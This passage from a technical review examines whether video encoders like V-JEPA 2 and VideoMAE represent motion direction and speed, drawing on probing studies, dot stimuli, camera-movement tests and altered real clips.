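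Popular Science attributes such failures to models examining a video frame by frame. This can only partly explain the failures of models that write code, because they can compute the motion with a program and read the result as a still image. Their failure without a hint may mean that they didn't try this, or that they stopped once they had found the decoy. There appear to be no published SpookyBench scores for the leading models of late 2026. Testing those models would require separating what they perceive directly from what they can work out with code.

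### Trying to train a detector

*Time Blindness* reports that InternVL2.5-8B and Qwen2-VL-7B still scored 0% on test clips after training on 100, 400 or 1,100 SpookyBench videos, which suggests that unfamiliar clips are not the models' only problem.

The researchers also tried an easier task on V-JEPA 2 and the image encoder DINOv3. The models only had to distinguish clips with a hidden word or object from clips of plain noise. The researchers added a classifier to each encoder and trained all the weights, including the encoder's. Accuracy on new clips stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing.

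DINOv3 was very unlikely to succeed, because it processed each frame separately and the researchers averaged the results. If single frames look the same in both classes, their averages do too. V-JEPA 2 combines frames, so its failure appears to be much stronger evidence that its architecture cannot extract this kind of motion.

However, V-JEPA 2 also failed on the clips it was trained on. When trained on 100 videos, it classified only 52.3% of them correctly. Large networks can usually memorise arbitrary labels for so few examples. If a network cannot, either its training set-up has a problem or it produces almost identical features for every noise clip. Neither explanation would show that the architecture is unable to detect motion.

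Frame size may have contributed. SpookyBench clips are 960 × 540 pixels, and V-JEPA 2 received 256 × 256. Shrinking a whole frame to that size merges about eight pixels into one, which blurs specks one to three pixels wide. Cropping would keep the specks sharp but leave only about an eighth of the frame, which might not include the hidden object.

The published details are also inconsistent. They give the number of passes through the training data as 30, 80 and 100 in different places, and report the same two accuracies once for new clips and once for training clips. Qwen3-VL-8B is listed at 0% on this two-way task, where guessing would give 50%, so it probably failed to produce usable answers. A more convincing test would use larger specks and first confirm that the training procedure works on an easy version, such as one with a faintly visible object.

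### Whether dots are simply unfamiliar

Internet video contains very few fields of moving dots, so networks trained on it may fail because the input is unfamiliar. The common reply is that dots are unfamiliar to people too, yet people can see the motion without training. In another experiment by Tangemann and colleagues, 12 people watched one-second dot videos and chose which of two shapes had moved. They did better than every optical flow model, and only the motion-energy model matched them.

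The reply is weaker than it sounds because people have relevant practice or experience. These participants had 20 practice trials, and some were trained vision scientists. The six people who watched SpookyBench had no such practice, but everyone has years of experience with things that are visible mainly through motion, such as a bird in a tree or an animal in long grass. People's success shows that a visual system can generalise to dots, but it doesn't show that a network with a different training history should.

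The motion-energy model is stronger evidence against the objection than human performance is. It found the objects even though neither its filters nor its segmentation network had been trained on dots, so unfamiliar input does not always lead to failure. When the same network learned its filters from rendered video, it could no longer find the objects, which suggests that ordinary training favours solutions that depend on appearance.

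The recurrent networks in *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning* were trained on moving dots and learned to report left or right from the dots alone. This is good evidence that neural networks can learn to detect motion without form, but little evidence about whether a large encoder trained on natural video can do so.

The fairest test of direction for such an encoder would be to train a probe on some dot videos and test it on others with new dot sizes, densities and speeds. Because the probe would already have seen dots, a failure could not be explained by its unfamiliarity with them, though the encoder might still process dots badly. Success would be strong evidence of a motion signal in the encoder, provided that dots re-enter at the opposite edge and the probe cannot compare frames by itself. Lowering the coherence step by step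 would then show whether the encoder follows only a few dots or combines motion across the whole frame. Accuracy should drop early if it follows only a few dots, but hold up at much lower coherence if it combines motion across the frame.

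## From clean stimuli to natural video

A video encoder may represent the direction of a ball on a bare floor but not the direction of motion in a street scene, or it may fail on moving dots but do well on ordinary footage. Two studies of V-JEPA 2 each applied its method to both clean and more complex clips. In both studies, the measured effect was much smaller on the complex clips, but neither drop by itself shows that the encoder no longer represented the motion.

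### The same method on harder clips

Joseph and colleagues repeated their layer-by-layer probing on the CLEVRER videos, which show several objects at once. They trained a separate probe for each of 48 kinds of object to predict its velocity. The R-squared for direction had reached 0.97 with the single ball, but the R-squared for velocity on CLEVRER was at most about 0.35 for individual kinds of object, and at most about 0.2 when averaged over all objects of one shape or material.

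Much of this drop could come from the probe's task. Suppose that the encoder registers every object's velocity perfectly, but always in the same few features, and that pooling adds the velocities together. If n objects of equal size move independently, the probe receives v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ and has to predict v₁. The best linear prediction then has

R² = 1/n.

Three moving objects would give 0.33, and five would give 0.2. A probe can do better only if the encoder stores a red cube's velocity in different features from a blue sphere's. Joseph and colleagues suggest that the link between a velocity and its object may be strongest in the middle layers, but they leave this for future work.

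A score of 0.35 could also occur with no motion signal at all. In the ball clips, the ball's average position alone gave an R-squared of 0.34. Position is a good cue in CLEVRER too, because an object that enters at the left edge must be moving right. The score could therefore come from position or from perfect motion signals that the probe cannot separate. Averaging only the patches that contain the object would remove most of the mixing of signals, and a probe given a single frame would show how much position contributes.

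In addition, the CLEVRER score is for velocity, which combines direction with speed, while 0.97 is for direction alone. Some CLEVRER objects stand still until another object hits them, and a collision changes an object's velocity partway through the clip. Each kind of object also appears in only some of the videos, so its probe has fewer examples.

The pattern of scores across layers carried over to CLEVRER better than the scores themselves. In three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and the largest VideoMAE V2, the CLEVRER scores rose at about the same depth as the scores for the single ball. Comparing layers is fairer than comparing scores between datasets because the objects and labels are the same at every layer. But on real footage, Joseph and colleagues found no such rise when they probed for the action in Something-Something v2 clips. Some of those actions differ only in direction, such as pushing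 something from left to right or from right to left, but a probe can tell most of the others apart without using direction.

In *Causal State Variables in V-JEPA 2 Latents*, the effect of deleting the direction signal also fell, from 43 times that of a random deletion on synthetic clips to 5.3 times on Kinetics.

This ratio can fall even if the direction signal stays equally strong. Natural clips differ from one another in far more ways than synthetic ones, so a random set of feature directions carries more of the variation, and deleting it does more damage. If a random deletion had an effect of 1 on synthetic clips and 8 on Kinetics, while the effect of deleting the motion-direction signal stayed at 43, the ratio would drop from 43 to 5.4. Random deletions that remove the same amount of variation on both kinds of clip would show whether this explains the drop.

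Labels are another possible cause. Kinetics labels each clip by human action, not direction of motion, so researchers have to add the direction themselves, for example by taking the main direction of optical flow. A single direction describes a dance or a football match poorly. Errors in these labels would weaken the measured effect regardless of what the encoder represents.

### What natural video adds

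When a clip contains several objects, it can be unclear which one the label describes. If two people of the same size walk towards each other at the same speed, their average motion is zero, so a probe that receives only the average motion could not distinguish them from two people standing still.

Many objects also lack a single velocity. When a person runs, the foot on the ground is briefly still while the other foot swings forward faster than the body. On a rolling wheel, the top moves at twice the speed of the hub and the bottom doesn't move. The outline of an approaching car expands in every direction. A rigid ball has none of these complications, so a probe can succeed on it even if researchers haven't specified which part's velocity it should predict.

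Occlusion both changes and interrupts visible motion. As a runner passes behind the left edge of a wall, the wall hides the front of her body first. The back of the visible part moves at her speed while its front stays at the wall's edge, so its centre moves at half her speed. Once the wall hides her completely, the image contains none of her motion. A model can then represent her direction only by retaining information from earlier frames, and clips of a fully visible ball can't test whether it does.

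Camera movement causes a more basic problem, because it separates an object's motion across the image from its motion through the scene. Suppose that a runner would cross the image to the right at 6 pixels per frame if the camera were still. If the camera instead turns to follow her, she stays in the middle of the frame and the background moves left at 6 pixels per frame. Her image velocity is

6 − 6 = 0.

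If the camera turns slightly too fast, at 8 pixels per frame, she drifts left at 2 pixels per frame while running right.

A runner who stays in the middle of the frame has no direction of motion under the definition used for synthetic clips, even though a viewer would say that she is running right. Both descriptions are correct, but they require different labels.

Camera motion can also mislead a probe that averages over the frame. If the runner fills 10 of 196 patches and moves right at 6 pixels per frame while the camera is still, the average motion is 10 × 6/196, or 0.3 pixels per frame to the right. If the camera follows her, the background moves left at the same speed, and the average is 186 × 6/196, or 5.7 pixels per frame to the left. A probe trained on single balls could therefore output "left" even if the encoder registered image motion perfectly at every patch.

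The runner's direction through the scene can still be recovered, because her velocity relative to the background is 0 − (−6) = 6 pixels per frame to the right. To test whether an encoder compares the two velocities, a researcher could render clips in which the runner and the camera move independently. One probe would predict her motion across the image, and another would predict her motion relative to the scene.

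Subtracting one background velocity works only if the camera turns without changing position. If the camera travels, near and far objects move differently in the image. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* illustrates this with an observer who looks at a fixed point on the ground while walking at 3 miles per hour past a scene whose nearest object is 7 metres away.

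If the fixed point is 10 metres away and everything lies directly to the observer's side, the nearest object moves backwards across the view at about 3.3 degrees per second, and an object 20 metres away moves forwards at about 3.8 degrees per second. The image therefore contains motion in opposite directions even though every object in the scene is stationary.

### What V-JEPA registers about camera movement

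A camera turn affects nearly every patch in the same way, so averaging the patches preserves its effect. Camera movement should therefore be easier to decode from natural video than the direction in which one object moves.

In *What, Where, and How*, Musa, Forghani and colleagues probed every layer of V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 for camera movement. The best scores exceeded 90 for area under the ROC curve, which is the percentage of pairs in which a probe ranks a clip that has the property above one that lacks it. Guessing gives 50.

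The best layers were 60 to 70% of the way through the networks, much later than the layers where the direction score rose for the single ball. The two depths are not directly comparable, because a quantity can become readable long before its score peaks.

Musa and colleagues also found near-chance scores for physical plausibility, whereas Joseph and colleagues had reported 85 to 95% for V-JEPA 2. Both teams probed the same families of encoder, so the difference probably comes from the clips or the probes. A high score in one set-up may not carry over to another, even on the same question.

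Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fovea-JEPA*, trained classifiers to name the type of camera movement from the frozen features of V-JEPA. The classifier that used V-JEPA was more accurate than the one that used VGGT, a network that reconstructs the camera's position and the three-dimensional layout of a scene.

Shi and colleagues then added reversed clips to the training set and changed the labels to match. This raised V-JEPA's overall accuracy but lowered its accuracy on several types of movement, while VGGT improved on every type. They conclude that V-JEPA has "geometric blind spots", regions of a clip where its features underrepresent geometry.

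The fall alone is weak evidence for this, because training a classifier on new examples can shift its errors from one class to another even if the features contain all the information it needs. Better evidence comes from a test that added VGGT's features to a limited number of clips. This worked better when a trained predictor selected clips where V-JEPA was likely to need help than when the clips were chosen at random. VGGT's features therefore supplied useful information that the V-JEPA classifier had not extracted, though V-JEPA's features might still have contained it in a form the classifier missed.

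Shi and colleagues also point out that different events can look alike. Zooming in resembles moving the camera forward, and an object's own motion can look like camera movement. A video of a ball moving across a still floor avoids both ambiguities.

Kim and colleagues compared clean and natural clips more closely by asking their two-billion-parameter video-language models about camera movement in simulated scenes and in real Kinetics videos. Guessing would be correct about 33% of the time. Some of the models had also trained on real clips whose motion the researchers had altered.

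| Encoder and training | Simulated scenes | Kinetics |
|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, ordinary training | 52.9% | 50.4% |
| SigLIP, with altered clips | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| V-JEPA, ordinary training | 92.4% | 69.8% |
| V-JEPA, with altered clips | 99.8% | 75.7% |

The better a model scored on the simulation, the more its score fell on real footage. V-JEPA, the best model, fell by 24 points but kept its lead. Some of the drop may come from errors in the labels, because Kim and colleagues labelled the Kinetics clips by optical flow, which can give the wrong label when a large object is moving.

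Their altered training clips may also have been too simple. To imitate a moving camera, they slid a cropping window across footage from a stationary camera. This shifts near and far objects by the same amount, which a camera traveling through a scene does not do.

### Drifting textures and photographs

Stimuli between a grating and a film can have some of the complexity of natural images while the motion is still specified exactly. *Motion clouds* describes one family, made by mixing many small drifting gratings at random positions. These stimuli look like moving natural textures without recognisable objects.

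The experimenter chooses a central velocity for the texture's components and how widely their velocities spread around it. With no spread, the whole texture slides rigidly, so its fine stripes flicker faster than its coarse ones. A network might identify the speed of a single grating from its flicker rate, but it can't identify the speed of this texture from any one rate. A wider spread makes the motion less uniform, much as lowering coherence does for dots.

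A related method gradually turns a natural video into a texture. Any video is a sum of drifting waves. Each wave has a strength and a phase, which sets the position of its light and dark bands. The method randomises the phases step by step and leaves the strengths unchanged, so shapes dissolve while the overall motion stays almost the same. Testing an encoder on these videos would show how much recognisable form a direction probe needs. If the probe's score fell after only a little randomisation, that would suggest that it depends on objects.

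Drifting photographs keep more of the natural image. *Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* uses patches of photographs that move behind a small fixed window, or aperture. Herrera-Esposito and Burge (2025), in *Supervised Quadratic Feature Analysis*, made a similar set with 41 horizontal speeds, from −6 to 6 degrees per second in steps of 0.3. Each speed has 800 clips, 500 for training and 300 for testing, and each clip shows a different random patch.

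The window is 60 pixels wide and covers 1 degree of visual angle. Each clip has 15 frames and lasts 250 milliseconds, so a speed of 6 degrees per second is 6 pixels per frame, and neighbouring speeds differ by only 0.3 pixels per frame. As with gratings, the texture always fills the window, which removes the position cue.

To imitate the eye, Herrera-Esposito and Burge then blurred the clips in space and time, halved their resolution and averaged each frame vertically. This leaves 15 frames of 30 brightness values each. A test of a video encoder would omit the averaging and could move the patches in any direction.

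These clips show why natural variation makes speed hard to estimate. Herrera-Esposito and Burge reduced each clip to the outputs of eight learned filters and had a classifier choose among the 41 speeds, where guessing would be right 2.4% of the time. The classifier reached 28.1% accuracy with filters chosen because their average output differed between speeds, and 89.4% with filters chosen by the squares and products of their outputs.

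The average output carries little information about motion because positive and negative responses nearly cancel, as they do for gratings with random phases. An early layer that scores low on natural textures may therefore still represent motion, but in a form that a linear probe can't decode.

*Optimal speed estimation in natural image movies predicts human performance* found that no single filter was strongly selective for speed on natural clips. Each filter responded to a narrow range of stripe widths, so its output depended on the image's content as well as its speed. Combining eight filters produced units with a clear preferred speed. A unit that looks sharply tuned when tested with a single grating at different speeds may therefore be much less reliable on natural images.

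People judge speed well in these clips. Three observers compared the speeds of thousands of pairs of clips, never seeing a clip twice, and they were 50 to 64% as sensitive as the best decoder. Each clip shows only one surface and contains no occlusion, which the researchers leave to future work. No published test of V-JEPA 2 appears to use these photographs or Motion Clouds.

### Altering real clips

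Kim and colleagues instead start with real footage, where the exact motion is unknown, and change it in a known way. Mirroring a clip swaps left and right, and playing it backward reverses every direction of motion. Re-timing, which shows a longer or shorter stretch of the video in the same number of frames, changes the speed. The researchers therefore know how the right answer changes without measuring the original velocity.

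To analyse a frozen encoder, they compare the features z of the original clip with the features z′ of the altered one. They first match the places and times of the tokens, so that the left side of the original lines up with the right side of its mirror image. They then calculate

content: c = (z + z′)/2
change: d = (z − z′)/2.

If two matched tokens are (5, 1) and (5, −1), the content is (5, 0) and the change is (0, 1). The first feature is the same in both clips, and the second changes sign.

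For reversal, the change is exactly zero with a frame-wise encoder such as SigLIP, but not with V-JEPA.

A change that differs from clip to clip is of little use to a probe. Kim and colleagues therefore measure its consistency, κ (kappa):

κ = ‖average of y d‖² / average of ‖d‖².

The sign y, which is 1 or −1, makes all the changes refer to the same direction, for example from leftward to rightward. If every clip changes by the same vector, κ is 1. If two clips change by (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is (0.5, 0.5), with squared length 0.5, so κ is 0.5. With n unrelated changes of equal length, κ is about 1/n. Kim and colleagues calculated κ from 840 clips, so unrelated changes would give about 0.001.

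| Encoder | Mirroring | Reversal | Half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0014 | no change | 0.0016 |
| ViCLIP | 0.0019 | 0.0012 | 0.042 |
| VideoMAE | 0.045 | 0.003 | 0.632 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, Large | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.080 |
| V-JEPA 2.1, giant | 0.074 | 0.039 | 0.167 |

Kim and colleagues stress that V-JEPA's changes are 20 to 100 times more consistent than SigLIP's, but their consistency is still low in absolute terms. For mirroring, the part shared by all clips makes up only 3% of the squared change in the Large encoder, and the rest varies from clip to clip.

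VideoMAE has by far the highest value for speed, possibly because of repeated frames. Slowing a short clip may require showing some frames twice, and a token that covers two identical frames contains no change. That would make slowed clips easy to recognise without estimating speed.

Consistency alone doesn't show that the shared change concerns motion, because mirroring also reverses faces, hands and positions. To separate these possibilities, Kim and colleagues mirrored a clip played forwards and the same clip played backwards, and compared how the model's features changed in each case.

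Mirroring alters appearance in the same way in the forward and backward clips, so if only appearance mattered, the two changes would point the same way and their cosine would be 1. But mirroring turns rightward motion into leftward motion in the forward clip and leftward motion into rightward motion in the backward clip, so if only direction mattered, the cosine would be −1.

In the visual features entering the language model, the cosine was 0.78 with SigLIP and −0.24 with V-JEPA. If the part of the change that flips is perpendicular to the part that doesn't, the flipping part's share of the squared length is (1 − cosine)/2, or 11% for SigLIP and 62% for V-JEPA. With V-JEPA, the share near the end of the language model, at the point where it answers, was 95% after ordinary training and 97% after training with altered clips.

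This is some of the best evidence for a direction signal on real footage, because neither appearance nor an object's average position can produce a change that flips. However, a record of the object's position at each time could also produce one.

### Speed that the usual training leaves unused

Kim and colleagues' test with two copies of a clip shows what can happen to such a signal in a complete system. In each of its 540 questions, one copy plays at the same speed as the other, or 1.6, 2.5 or 4 times as fast. Those three ratios do not occur in the training clips.

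The probe on the frozen V-JEPA features scored 86.7%, while the model with ordinary training scored 33.7%, barely above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Part of the loss happened inside the language model, where a probe at the answer position could read the speed relation with only about 50% accuracy. The model gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed counterpart in 89% of cases.

The ordinary training material included some language about speed. In a closely related mixture, 1.6% of the examples contained words such as "faster", "slower" or "time-lapse". But a model can usually produce such a word by recognising the scene, without measuring motion.

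Training on a mixture in which only about 6% of the examples were altered clips raised the score to 92.8%, and further training on the same mixture raised it to 98.7%. With SigLIP and the same clips, the score reached only 55.7%. The model learned to answer extra questions about whether a clip was running forwards or backwards, but this did not help with speed.

The skill also transferred to clips that looked different from the training examples. On Kinetics, which the researchers had not used for speed training, the V-JEPA model scored 98.5%. When the two playbacks appeared one after the other instead of together, it scored 93.9%, compared with 39.4% after ordinary training. On the speed questions in TOMATO, which other researchers wrote, training on altered clips raised the score by 62.9 points.

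The amount of change between frames could still explain much of this, since it was enough to identify the faster copy in every clip that Kim and colleagues checked. The experiment shows that a model can fail to use a readable speed cue in natural video and can learn to use it, but not that the cue measures velocity.

For direction, the choice of encoder mattered more than the altered clips. Before the researchers added these clips, V-JEPA scored 19.7 points higher than SigLIP on direction questions from existing benchmarks. Adding them raised V-JEPA's score by only about 4 points. The ordinary training already provided some signal for learning direction, because it included questions based on Something-Something v2 labels, many of which name a direction.

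Natural questions remained much harder than the altered clips. The four-billion-parameter V-JEPA model scored 99.0% on new clips that tested combinations of mirroring and reversal. On 1,350 questions from five benchmarks whose answers change when the clip runs backwards, it answered correctly for both the forward and reversed versions 47.7% of the time. The best of four other models of similar size scored 31.9%. Those questions also cover actions such as opening and closing, so the gap doesn't measure direction alone. It does show how far near-perfect scores can fall outside the format of the training clips.

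### The argument from a clean clip to a natural one

The argument for extending the ball results to natural video starts from the claim that a probe can read direction from clips it did not train on. V-JEPA 2's scores are high enough to accept this claim. But the new clips showed the same ball on the same floor under the same light as the training clips, and differed mainly in where the ball started.

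A probe could read direction from a model that has no motion signal by combining positions with the times at which they occur. The published controls on the ball clips don't rule this out, and neither does mirroring or reversing real clips.

The argument then holds only if the encoder represents natural clips the way it represents the ball clips. Joseph and colleagues warn that their clips may not reflect how the encoder represents natural video. Success on the ball clips may depend on how little else varies in them. Suppose that in the ball clips, direction contributes a variance of 1 to some feature and everything else contributes 0.03. The R-squared is 1/1.03, or 0.97. If natural clips add a variance of 2 from faces, trees and lighting, it falls to 1/3.03, or 0.33, even though the direction signal is unchanged.

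A probe with access to other features could cancel some of this variation, but it would have to learn how from natural clips. In Lee and colleagues' study, a probe trained on drawn shapes averaged only 42.8% on clips with photographed objects or backgrounds.

The encoder's signal also has to reflect the right motion. On the bare floor, the ball's motion, the motion in the image and the motion relative to the scene are all the same. They differ when the camera moves, so scores on the ball can't show which of them the encoder registers. High scores for camera movement can't show this either, because an encoder could register the background's motion perfectly and ignore the runner.

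To draw conclusions about what a video-language model can report, we must also assume that it uses the information its encoder supplies. The speed result shows that this assumption can fail for models with ordinary training. Training can close part of the gap between what the encoder supplies and what the model reports, and some of what a model learns from clean clips carries over to real video. After training only on drawn shapes, Lee and colleagues' model improved from 43.1% to 64.5% on real video.

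A model that fails on a clean stimulus may still succeed on natural video, because stripes and dots may be unlike its training data. It may have learned to detect motion only where there are textured surfaces and recognisable objects, as in footage of a street.

Neuroscientists face a related difficulty. *Motion clouds* notes that it is hard to predict how neurons in the motion area MT will respond to natural scenes from their responses to simple patterns. Similarly, the decoders that failed on Dunnhofer and colleagues' appearance-free clips had worked on the natural originals, so their failure may be a poor guide to how they handle natural video.

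Changing one property at a time would separate the effects of simplicity from those of strangeness. A researcher could begin with the ball on a bare floor, then replace the floor with a photograph, add a second ball, place a wall in front of both balls, and finally move the camera. At each step, the researcher would test one probe trained only on the bare-floor clips and another trained on the new clips. If only the first probe failed, the encoder would still represent the direction, but in a different form or mixed with other signals. If both failed as soon as the second ball was added, the researcher would first check whether the probe could distinguish the two balls.
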